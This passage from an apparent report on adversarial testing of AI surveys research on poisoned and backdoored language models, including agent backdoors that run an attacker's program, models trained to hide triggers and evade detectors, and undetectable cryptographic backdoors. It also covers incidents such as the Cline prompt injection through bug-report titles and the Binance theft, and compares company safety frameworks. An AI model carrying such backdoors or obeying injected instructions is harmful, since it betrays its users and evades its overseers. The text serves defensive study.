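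The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two further experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. More training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. In the other, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example conversations, so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

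The researchers chose gibberish, a mild behaviour, partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. It believes an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, rather than producing enough of it.

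### A harmful action that survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three small models, then trained the models on clean data to be agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

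One trigger was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which would already appear on the company's own computers. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on only 13.1% of prompts with the file path. Success rose with size, but results from three small models are weak evidence about much larger ones.

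The file-path trigger would suit a dedicated adversary particularly well because the backdoor stays inactive until the agent works for the organisation the adversary wants to disrupt. Tests elsewhere would miss it. Ability tests don't reveal it either, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

Hu and colleagues also cut the poison containing the rare string 200-fold, to 2,500 documents, which lowered the success rate of their harmful backdoor from 20% to 1.4% in single training runs. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that gave Souly and colleagues a reliable gibberish backdoor. The models and training differed, but the comparison suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for every kind of backdoor.

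Safety training may not remove a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that several kinds of safety training failed to do so in Anthropic's earlier research on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors. Training a model on a red team's successful attacks can even teach it to hide its trigger, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026). Christiano's loop of search and retraining could therefore remove the failures that B finds but leave the planted one in place.

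### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A company that trains a model for somebody else has far more control over it than an outsider who poisons the web. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a company can plant backdoors that no efficient test will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any loan approved by adjusting the last digits of the requested amount.

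"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes how a firm hired to train a bank's loan-approval program could hide a backdoor in it. One of the paper's methods works for any program that sorts inputs into classes. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a hidden check to the program, which then gives the answer the firm wants whenever small details of an application form a valid signature. To find even one application on which the altered program differs from the honest one, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Even a bank that had collected several doctored applications could not make a new one. The guarantee covers only a bank that submits applications and sees the decisions. Someone who examines the program's internals might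 notice the check.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model, its training data and the random numbers used in training. The firm follows the standard training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers two kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, both far simpler than a language model. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the single-layer networks, the problem is to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random graph. Khilar cites later work that extends such results to image-recognition networks and, for one class of network, hides the backdoor even from a detector with unlimited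 computing power.

These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only contribute training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If 10,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model this rule, a defender with 10,000 examples of the same kind could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

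Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on all sixteen numbers in a way that is hard to learn, neither side's models did better than chance.

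The result is encouraging for a defender who has already collected triggers, perhaps after an incident, and wants to block new ones. It doesn't help a red team find the first trigger, because the proof assumes the defender already has representative examples.

### Looking inside the model

A defender who has the model's weights can look for signs of a backdoor without guessing the whole trigger. Microsoft built a scanner that uses three such signs: backdoored models tend to show unusual attention to trigger words, repeat pieces of their poisoned training text, and respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor.

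This imprecision makes the search much easier. If any one word of a four-word trigger is enough, about one in twelve prompts of 1,000 random words will set off the backdoor, compared with one in 5.8 quadrillion if all four words must appear in order.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even at a 1% rate, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about eleven false alarms for every real detection. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

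Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their test backdoors responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter. Their method gave those prompts by far the highest scores, and milder mentions of Harry Potter also stood out a little, so a defender could use them to work towards the trigger. The method was worse at ranking prompts for a backdoor triggered by a fixed tag, perhaps because few natural prompts resemble a tag. The researchers also made the task easier by including some groups of related prompts in the test that they had specified by hand.

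Khilar's method uses only the suspect model's weights and doesn't require running it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the token it ranked highest in the whole vocabulary was part of the real trigger. But when Khilar trained eight backdoored models to evade the method's measurement, it failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before. As with KataGo, a defence that handled existing attacks failed against an attacker who had prepared for it.

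Other methods recognise a trigger when it arrives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites monitors that almost perfectly separated sleeper agents about to misbehave from those that were not. *LLM Forensics* (2026) got similarly good results in models that switch language when triggered, but found that the internal features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour. Such a monitor could stop an attack while the model is in use, but a red team can't use it to find out which trigger to try.

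### Keeping poison out of the training data

Developers can also filter the training data, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filters that caught every example in a standard poisoned set caught less than 6% of a subtler one. In their experiments, the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number, so Souly and colleagues' finding does not hold for every kind of poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training text to remove the poison, but Draganov and colleagues' attack still worked after another model paraphrased every example.

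Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources of text, but they consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the harmful command before it can do damage. A developer can restrict what the agent may run, or require a person to approve risky commands, without knowing that a backdoor exists.

### Situations a red team cannot construct

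A red team cannot test a situation that it cannot construct. Christiano's example is a system that fails only when its input contains a hash collision. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, and a collision is two different files with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for a good hash function, so even a red team that knew about this weakness could not demonstrate it. With 256-bit fingerprints, trial and error would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, or ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

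If a collision never occurs naturally either, the failure may never matter, since Christiano's B only has to be better than nature at finding failures. The failure does matter if an adversary can produce a collision, perhaps by discovering a flaw in the hash function years later. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor is worse, because the attacker holds the key from the start and can produce triggers at will, and a bigger red team would not help the bank find them.

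Red teams face a milder version of this problem when they try to imitate real use, which can involve months of genuine email and real consequences. If the model recognises the imitation as a test, it may behave differently.

Christiano proposes blurring the system's inputs or replacing them with more abstract ones, so that situations the red team cannot construct look the same to the system as ones it can. The bank could round every requested amount to the nearest thousand before passing it to the program, which would erase a signature hidden in the last digits. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence that adds random noise to each input. It works only if the defender knows how large the hidden changes can be, because an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

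For the hash collision, a separate program could compare the two files and tell the system only whether their hashes match. The red team could then test the dangerous case by reporting a match, without finding a collision. But the separate program still sees the original files, so it would have to be trustworthy. Blurring and abstraction also discard detail that the system may need. A loan program can work without the last three digits of a loan amount, but a program that checks software for security flaws has to read every character.

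## Incidents: people who attacked AI systems in use

Researchers and paid testers played the attacker in all the experiments so far. These experiments show what an attacker could do, but not whether anyone else wants to do it or would make the effort. Attacks on AI systems in ordinary use are better evidence of that. The attackers have ranged from bored internet users to, if the FBI is right, the North Korean government.

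### Tay's first day online

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was soon posting praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. In a public apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". News reports traced much of the campaign to users of the message board 4chan, who seem to have wanted to amuse themselves and embarrass Microsoft.

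The attackers needed no special skill or access. One weakness was that Tay would repeat offensive text if a user told it to, though Microsoft never published a full account of what went wrong. Tay's replies were public, so once a few people found an attack that worked, everyone else could copy it.

Lee wrote that Microsoft had run user studies and prepared for many kinds of abuse before launching Tay, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The company's older chatbot, XiaoIce, also had a good record with about 40 million users in China. That record looked like excellent evidence, but it was little help in predicting how a chatbot would respond to people who set out to make it misbehave.

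Microsoft fixed the problem by withdrawing Tay. Its successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion, which made it safer but less useful. The harm was mostly offence and embarrassment, so Tay is weak evidence about catastrophes. It does show that many people will join an attack that takes almost no effort, even with no prospect of profit.

### Traffic cones

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group of San Francisco activists called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis. A car with a cone on it switched on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. Dara Kerr of NPR described the method that August in *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*. Two masked people would run up to a car, put the cone in place and leave.

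The activists wanted fewer cars on the streets and hoped to stop the state from letting Waymo and Cruise expand their services. They made no money from the attacks. Each attack took seconds and required no knowledge of the software, and the group posted videos so that others could do the same.

The car's response was hardly a malfunction, since stopping is often the safest thing a driverless car can do when it detects something wrong. A developer who counts only crashes would score a stopped car as a success, but these attackers wanted the cars to stop. A safe response to accidents can therefore be a weakness against someone who wants disruption, but removing it could make accidents more likely.

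Putting cones on Waymo's cars did no harm beyond blocking some traffic. Waymo called the attacks vandalism and said it would notify the police, but the immediate fix was to lift off the cone. The method is also hard to use on many cars, because somebody has to reach each one. A San Francisco prankster affected more cars without touching any. According to a Fortune headline from August 2026, the prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street.

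California approved the expansion in August 2023 despite the activists' campaign. Two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California then suspended Cruise's permits, which took more robotaxis off the road than the campaign had.

People can stop a robotaxi without finding a flaw in its software. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo. Estimates of how likely attackers are to search for rare failures should account for these cruder alternatives.

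### Instructions in a bug report

The February 2026 attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, was a prompt injection with real victims. Cline's developers used an AI model to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could make the model run commands. An attacker could use those commands to reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

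In *Clinejection*, Khan wrote that Cline had not responded to a private warning in January. After Khan published the findings on 9 February, Cline quickly removed the vulnerable bug-sorting system. But according to Khan, someone else had already found a public test of the method and used it against Cline. The company then failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. On 17 February, the attacker used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent program, without asking.

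The altered version had about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. Some of these probably came from automated systems, so the number of people affected may be lower. Cline cancelled the remaining credential and changed how it publishes updates.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and the aim is unclear. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so this may have been a prank or a demonstration. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose to install something fairly harmless. The attacker could have used the same access to install a program that stole passwords.

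The attacker's effort was probably small too, because they apparently copied a method that Khan had already developed, while attackers in the contest run by Jain and colleagues had to search for one that worked. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly people reuse a known weakness than of how hard they look for new ones.

### Five months inside Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies it. Binance's own investigation, as summarised in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), describes four stages:

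1. In June, an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets, which store and trade its cryptocurrency, installed software that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers had learned what the engineer and others on the team did.
2. In September, the hackers offered a second engineer a job at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
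3. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers.

The hackers emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes and then moved on to others. Binance received an alert about the large transfers, but the last theft came nearly four hours after the first.

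The hackers put much of their effort into deceiving people. Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that the engineer in June clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. To win the second engineer's trust, the hackers shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. Greig reports that they also destroyed their tools and traces as they went, which slowed the investigation.

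Binance closed for several days and used its reserves to replace the stolen coins. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by 3 November. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance also rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. Binance promised to spend more on AI that detects attacks.

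### What the AI tool contributed

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the hack was the victim's own AI tool. The other steps relied on familiar weaknesses, such as a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and none needed an AI model. Segal calls it the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

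Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in concern about fake interviews. But Binance's account supports the description of the attack, and that interest would have given Segal more reason to exaggerate the role of AI than to play it down.

It is not clear from the public accounts how the tool helped. It may have obeyed hidden instructions, which would be a failure of the model. Or it may have worked as intended for someone who appeared to be an authorised engineer, a problem that a red team testing only the model would miss. The theft is therefore good evidence that capable attackers will use a company's AI systems when convenient, but weak evidence that they search for rare failures in them.

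The case is much better evidence of persistence. The hackers behind the theft returned after Binance caught them in June, and they used what they had learned from the failed attempt. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

The possible profit could justify a long campaign, even one that will probably fail. Subtracting the frozen assets leaves about $3.45 billion. The hackers may keep much less, since one researcher told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If the group expected to keep $1 billion from a successful attack and had a 2% chance of success, a campaign costing less than $20 million would be worth running. That amount would pay for a large team for five months.

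TraderTraitor only partly fits the definition of a dedicated adversary. It is capable and persistent, but it wants money and moves between targets. The FBI also blames it for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. Disruption was a side effect at Binance, but the same access would probably have been just as useful to someone who wanted to shut the exchange down.

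### Waymo and the construction closures

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes failures on freeways that happened without anyone arranging them. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

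Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May to work on how its cars handle construction zones (SFist, 2026) and began bringing them back in late July. It also recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 drives into such zones, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. The failures continued after the corrections in May. A repair can fix the cases engineers have seen and miss others in the same failure regime, as happened with DeepMind's humanoid and KataGo. Waymo has not published enough to tell whether that happened here.

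Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. This record and the regulator's complaint can both be right. Waymo says the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not count in a comparison of injury crashes. Even if one of them had ended in a crash, the average would hardly have changed.

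Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the older miles in the comparison may be weak evidence about the current cars. Most people would still be right to prefer a driver with 82% fewer injury crashes. But a road crew's safety depends on how the car behaves in one particular situation.

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 and had to pause them about six months later. Construction work is a normal part of driving, so Waymo got repeated warnings of this kind of failure by chance before anybody was hurt. A rarer kind of failure might come without warning, and an attacker who knew about it would have no reason to give one.

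### Most software flaws go unused

The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. It also cited the security firm VulnCheck, which says that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that this share has stayed roughly the same. These figures are the best evidence against assuming that somebody will exploit every weakness.

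We would expect this low rate from Bier's model. Many flaws are hard to use, affect software that few people run, or give access to nothing of value, and an attacker needs only one good way in. A defender who treats all 100,000 flaws as equally urgent will spend most of the budget on ones that nobody would have used. Likewise, if a red team finds 500 ways to make an AI model behave badly, its developers should start with those that an attacker could easily trigger and would gain from.

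Even if attackers exploit a constant percentage of recorded flaws, they exploit twice as many when the number of recorded flaws doubles. At 1.4%, they would be exploiting about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws. The true figure may be higher, because defenders can count an exploited flaw only if they notice the attack and work out which flaw it used.

The 1.4% is also an average over very different systems, so it cannot tell the owner of a valuable one what to expect. Suppose 1% of all flaws are in systems that capable attackers badly want to break into, and attackers exploit half of those. Suppose they exploit 0.9% of the rest. The overall rate is then

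(0.01 × 0.5) + (0.99 × 0.009) ≈ 0.014

which is 1.4%. A company that applied this average to a flaw in one of the valuable systems would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 36. The figures are invented, but Binance's 57 other suspected threats in one year suggest that attackers do concentrate on a few targets.

A valuable system can also have many flaws. Even if each flaw had only the average 1.4% chance of being exploited, independently of the others, there would be about a 51% chance that attackers exploit at least one flaw in a system with 50.

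Finally, databases of software flaws leave out many of the weaknesses in these incidents. They usually don't list jailbreaks, and they are unlikely to list a Waymo car's response to a cone or an engineer's willingness to take a job interview. VulnCheck's percentage therefore describes attackers' interest in ordinary software flaws, and the rate for failure regimes in AI models could be higher or lower. Nobody has a comparable count of those regimes, since that would require a list of the ones attackers never used.

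### Which attacks become public

Public incidents are a poor sample of all attacks. Tay's attackers and the activists with cones wanted an audience. Cryptocurrency thefts are hard to hide because the transfers appear on public ledgers and customers notice when an exchange closes. A spy who copies a company's data through its AI assistant wants nobody to know, and the company may never find out. An attacker who has found a failure and is saving it for later leaves even less evidence.

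Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that employees who report a suspected fake job interview have to admit they were looking for another job. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance, but expects such reports to arrive late and incomplete unless companies promise in advance not to punish the employee. Companies may fear lawsuits or lost customers. Non-disclosure terms also keep the results of some jailbreak bounties secret.

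Incident databases can also make attacks seem more common than they are. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes the launch of a product that lets AI agents trade cryptocurrency. An AI-generated summary cites "plausible future risks" as the concern. A hazard list can reasonably include such entries, but counting them as attacks would give the wrong number. The count could also rise because of more news coverage or a change in the sorting software.

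These problems affect some conclusions much more than others. A handful of well-documented cases can show that hostile people attack AI systems, that some do it without profit, and that at least one group works for months and returns after a setback. But news stories alone, however many there are, can't show what fraction of AI systems attackers target or how often they succeed, because that also requires counting the systems they left alone and the attempts that failed.

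### No catastrophe so far

None of these attacks killed anyone, and there seems to be no public case of an adversary causing mass deaths by triggering a rare failure in an AI system. This is somewhat reassuring, because language models have been widely available since late 2022. If many capable groups were trying to use the models' failures for mass harm, we would probably have seen partial successes or bungled attempts.

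But three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare events. The rule of three applies to time as well as to tests. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, three years without one rule out only rates above about one a year, at 95% confidence. Kaur's likelihood ratio gives a similar answer. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 10% or 1%, and both seem equally likely at first. Three quiet years lower the probability that it is 10% only from 50% to 43%.

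The rate is unlikely to be constant. A chatbot that could only write text gave an attacker few ways to cause a disaster, but companies now let AI agents run commands and handle money. A quiet year with few such agents is weak evidence about a year with many. Attackers' abilities also change, and outsiders cannot see a group that is still preparing. In July 2026, for example, the hackers inside Binance's network of contacts had stolen nothing from it.

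Past losses are also a poor guide to the size of the next loss. Greig cites figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis in which the average reported loss per North Korean attack on cryptocurrency firms rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. A planner who took the $1.4 billion Bybit theft as the worst case would have underestimated the Binance theft by a factor of 4.5. That planner would have had years of data on similar attacks by the same country, far more than anyone has on attempts to cause a catastrophe through an AI system.

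## Policies and expert judgement: the adversary that risk plans assume

Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, so people who write risk plans have to decide which attacker to prepare for. AI companies have been doing this since 2023. Cryptographers and nuclear regulators faced the same decision much earlier, and each developed a rule that AI planners can use.

### The enemy knows the system

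In an 1883 article on military ciphers, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Under Kerckhoffs's principle, users have to protect only the key, a short secret that they can quickly replace if it leaks.

For an AI developer, the principle means that a safeguard should still work against people who know how it works. Someone who knows how a cipher works still lacks the key, but a language model has nothing that corresponds to a key, so an attacker who has its weights has nearly everything they need. If an attacker learns which inputs make the model fail, the developer has to retrain it or add a filter, and the repair may miss other inputs in the same failure regime.

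Secrecy can still help as an extra layer of defence. The security measures Anthropic planned in 2024 included fake model weights, meant to expose intruders who target them (Anthropic, 2026). These are the AI equivalent of the decoy machines Bier describes.

Kerckhoffs's principle covers what the attacker knows, but not how much money or time the attacker has. A modern cipher is safe from an enemy who knows the whole design only because the enemy doesn't have enough money or time to try every key. Planners therefore need a separate assumption about the attacker's resources.

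### A written description of the attacker

Nuclear regulators set out the adversary they assume in a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers that a site must be able to withstand. In the United States, the public version describes well-trained people who are willing to kill or be killed. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and help from an employee, and they may also attack the plant's computers. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. At least once every three years, a red team in the old military sense tests the guards at each nuclear power plant by staging a mock attack. The design basis threat determines the team's strength.

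The threat description also limits what a plant's owner has to do. Under a separate US rule from 1967, owners need not design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. Defending against those attacks is the government's job. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the threat description in 2007, it also left stopping a hijacked airliner to other agencies, though plants still had to prepare to limit the damage. The regulator can therefore admit that stronger attackers exist without asking each plant to defeat them. AI companies have no settled arrangement of this kind, so if a company concludes that it cannot stop a hostile state, it is unclear who should.

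A regulator can also set the limit in the wrong place. In 2006, GAO reviewed how the commission had updated its threat description after September 11, 2001. The commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. GAO said this made it appear that the commission had considered what plants could feasibly defend against, and not only what terrorists might do.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

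In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND graded the attackers who might try to steal an AI model:

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
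| 4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND matched five grades of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop most attackers of the corresponding grade. It expected a company to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

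The scale is about theft, but it can also roughly grade the attackers in the jailbreak exercises. GAO's staff got their attack plans in under 12 hours with common techniques, which an attacker of the lowest grade could also do. FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 is a little above the grade 2 budget and about a seventieth of the grade 3 budget. Neither exercise came close to the effort that RAND expects from a state.

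### Two uses of an attacker in a safety framework

A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing severe risks from its models. It can refer to attackers to define when a model needs stronger safeguards, for example when the model could help a novice make a known weapon. It can also refer to them to define how hard those safeguards should be to defeat.

The Frontier Model Forum found that most published thresholds for biological risk are based on whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise. Companies that set such thresholds may still expect skilled attackers. Novices are a sensible group to consider when deciding whether a model is dangerous, because they have the most to gain from its help. But their skill is a poor guide to how strong the safeguards should be, because a novice can copy a jailbreak that an expert has published.

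### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, covers stronger attackers as models become more capable. At each threshold Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that certain people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe:

- If a model could help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, the argument should cover individuals and relatively small teams.
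- If it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, the argument should cover well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Security should be roughly at RAND's SL4.
- If it could automate AI research, the argument should cover users backed by the most powerful states, as well as malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive.

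These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic promises less for itself. It expects to meet the recommendation at the lowest threshold but doesn't guarantee it, because of "continually adaptive attackers". At the highest threshold, it promises security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and published reports, but again doesn't guarantee a level of safety.

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now says that it would strongly consider pausing. Its explanation is that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

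Anthropic also narrowed its assumed attacker earlier, in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's influence from its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later, it first applied that standard to a model. The exclusion may have been reasonable, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but it raises the same question GAO asked about nuclear plants.

Anthropic's protections include red teaming, bug bounties and the monitoring of real threats. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). It hoped this would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers with large teams. Anthropic then built an automated red-teaming system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers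 between April and September. On 6 October it declared the goal met.

This pass mark is unusual because, like Kaur's positive control, it measures the red team instead of the model. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the difficulty of the comparison depended on who entered the bounties. A system that outperforms several hundred outsiders might still miss what a thousand full-time specialists would find.

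### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets the rules in California and the EU. Its tiers describe whom a model could help and how much. For biological and chemical risks, a second-tier model helps novices create known threats, and a third-tier model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. For cyberattacks, the second tier concerns small organisations. A model can reach the third tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, which would let even an unskilled attacker do great damage.

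None of these tiers specifies how strong an attacker the safeguards must withstand. OpenAI can release a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. It judges this from all the available evidence, starting with automated tests and then checking their results against other sources, including red teaming by human experts.

OpenAI treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is much safer than treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

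"Critical" is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which remains in force. OpenAI defines it as a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models at this level need safeguards even during development.

METR also quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2025. The framework's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is reached when a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect model weights, with stricter protection for models that could automate AI research.

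DeepMind's standard is an adequate safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Red teaming can supply some of the evidence. As with Anthropic's "strong argument", whether the case is adequate depends on who judges it and how sceptical they are.

### The EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and document the tests. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, requires companies that sign it to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. They must also specify which attackers their security should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others they expect. A signatory therefore has to plan for hostile states only if it expects them to attack.

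To pass, a signatory must judge the remaining risk acceptable by criteria it sets itself. METR notes that these criteria must include measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that describes how they approach a list of subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased weights. The law does not specify which attackers a developer must plan for, and it does not require red teaming. A developer complies by publishing a framework that covers the list, following it and meeting the law's reporting duties, so a company that planned only for amateur attackers could comply if it disclosed this in its framework.

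| Document | Attackers covered | Red teaming | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Small teams at first, then well-resourced teams, then state-backed users and insiders | Among the company's protections | A strong argument, without guarantees |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Novices, small organisations and experts whom the model could help | Additional evidence | Remaining risk within acceptable levels |
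| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Low to medium resourced actors, for weapons | One source of evidence | An adequate safety case |
| EU Code of Practice | Outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | The AI Act requires adversarial testing | Risk acceptable by the company's own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | The company decides | Not required | Publishing a framework and following it |

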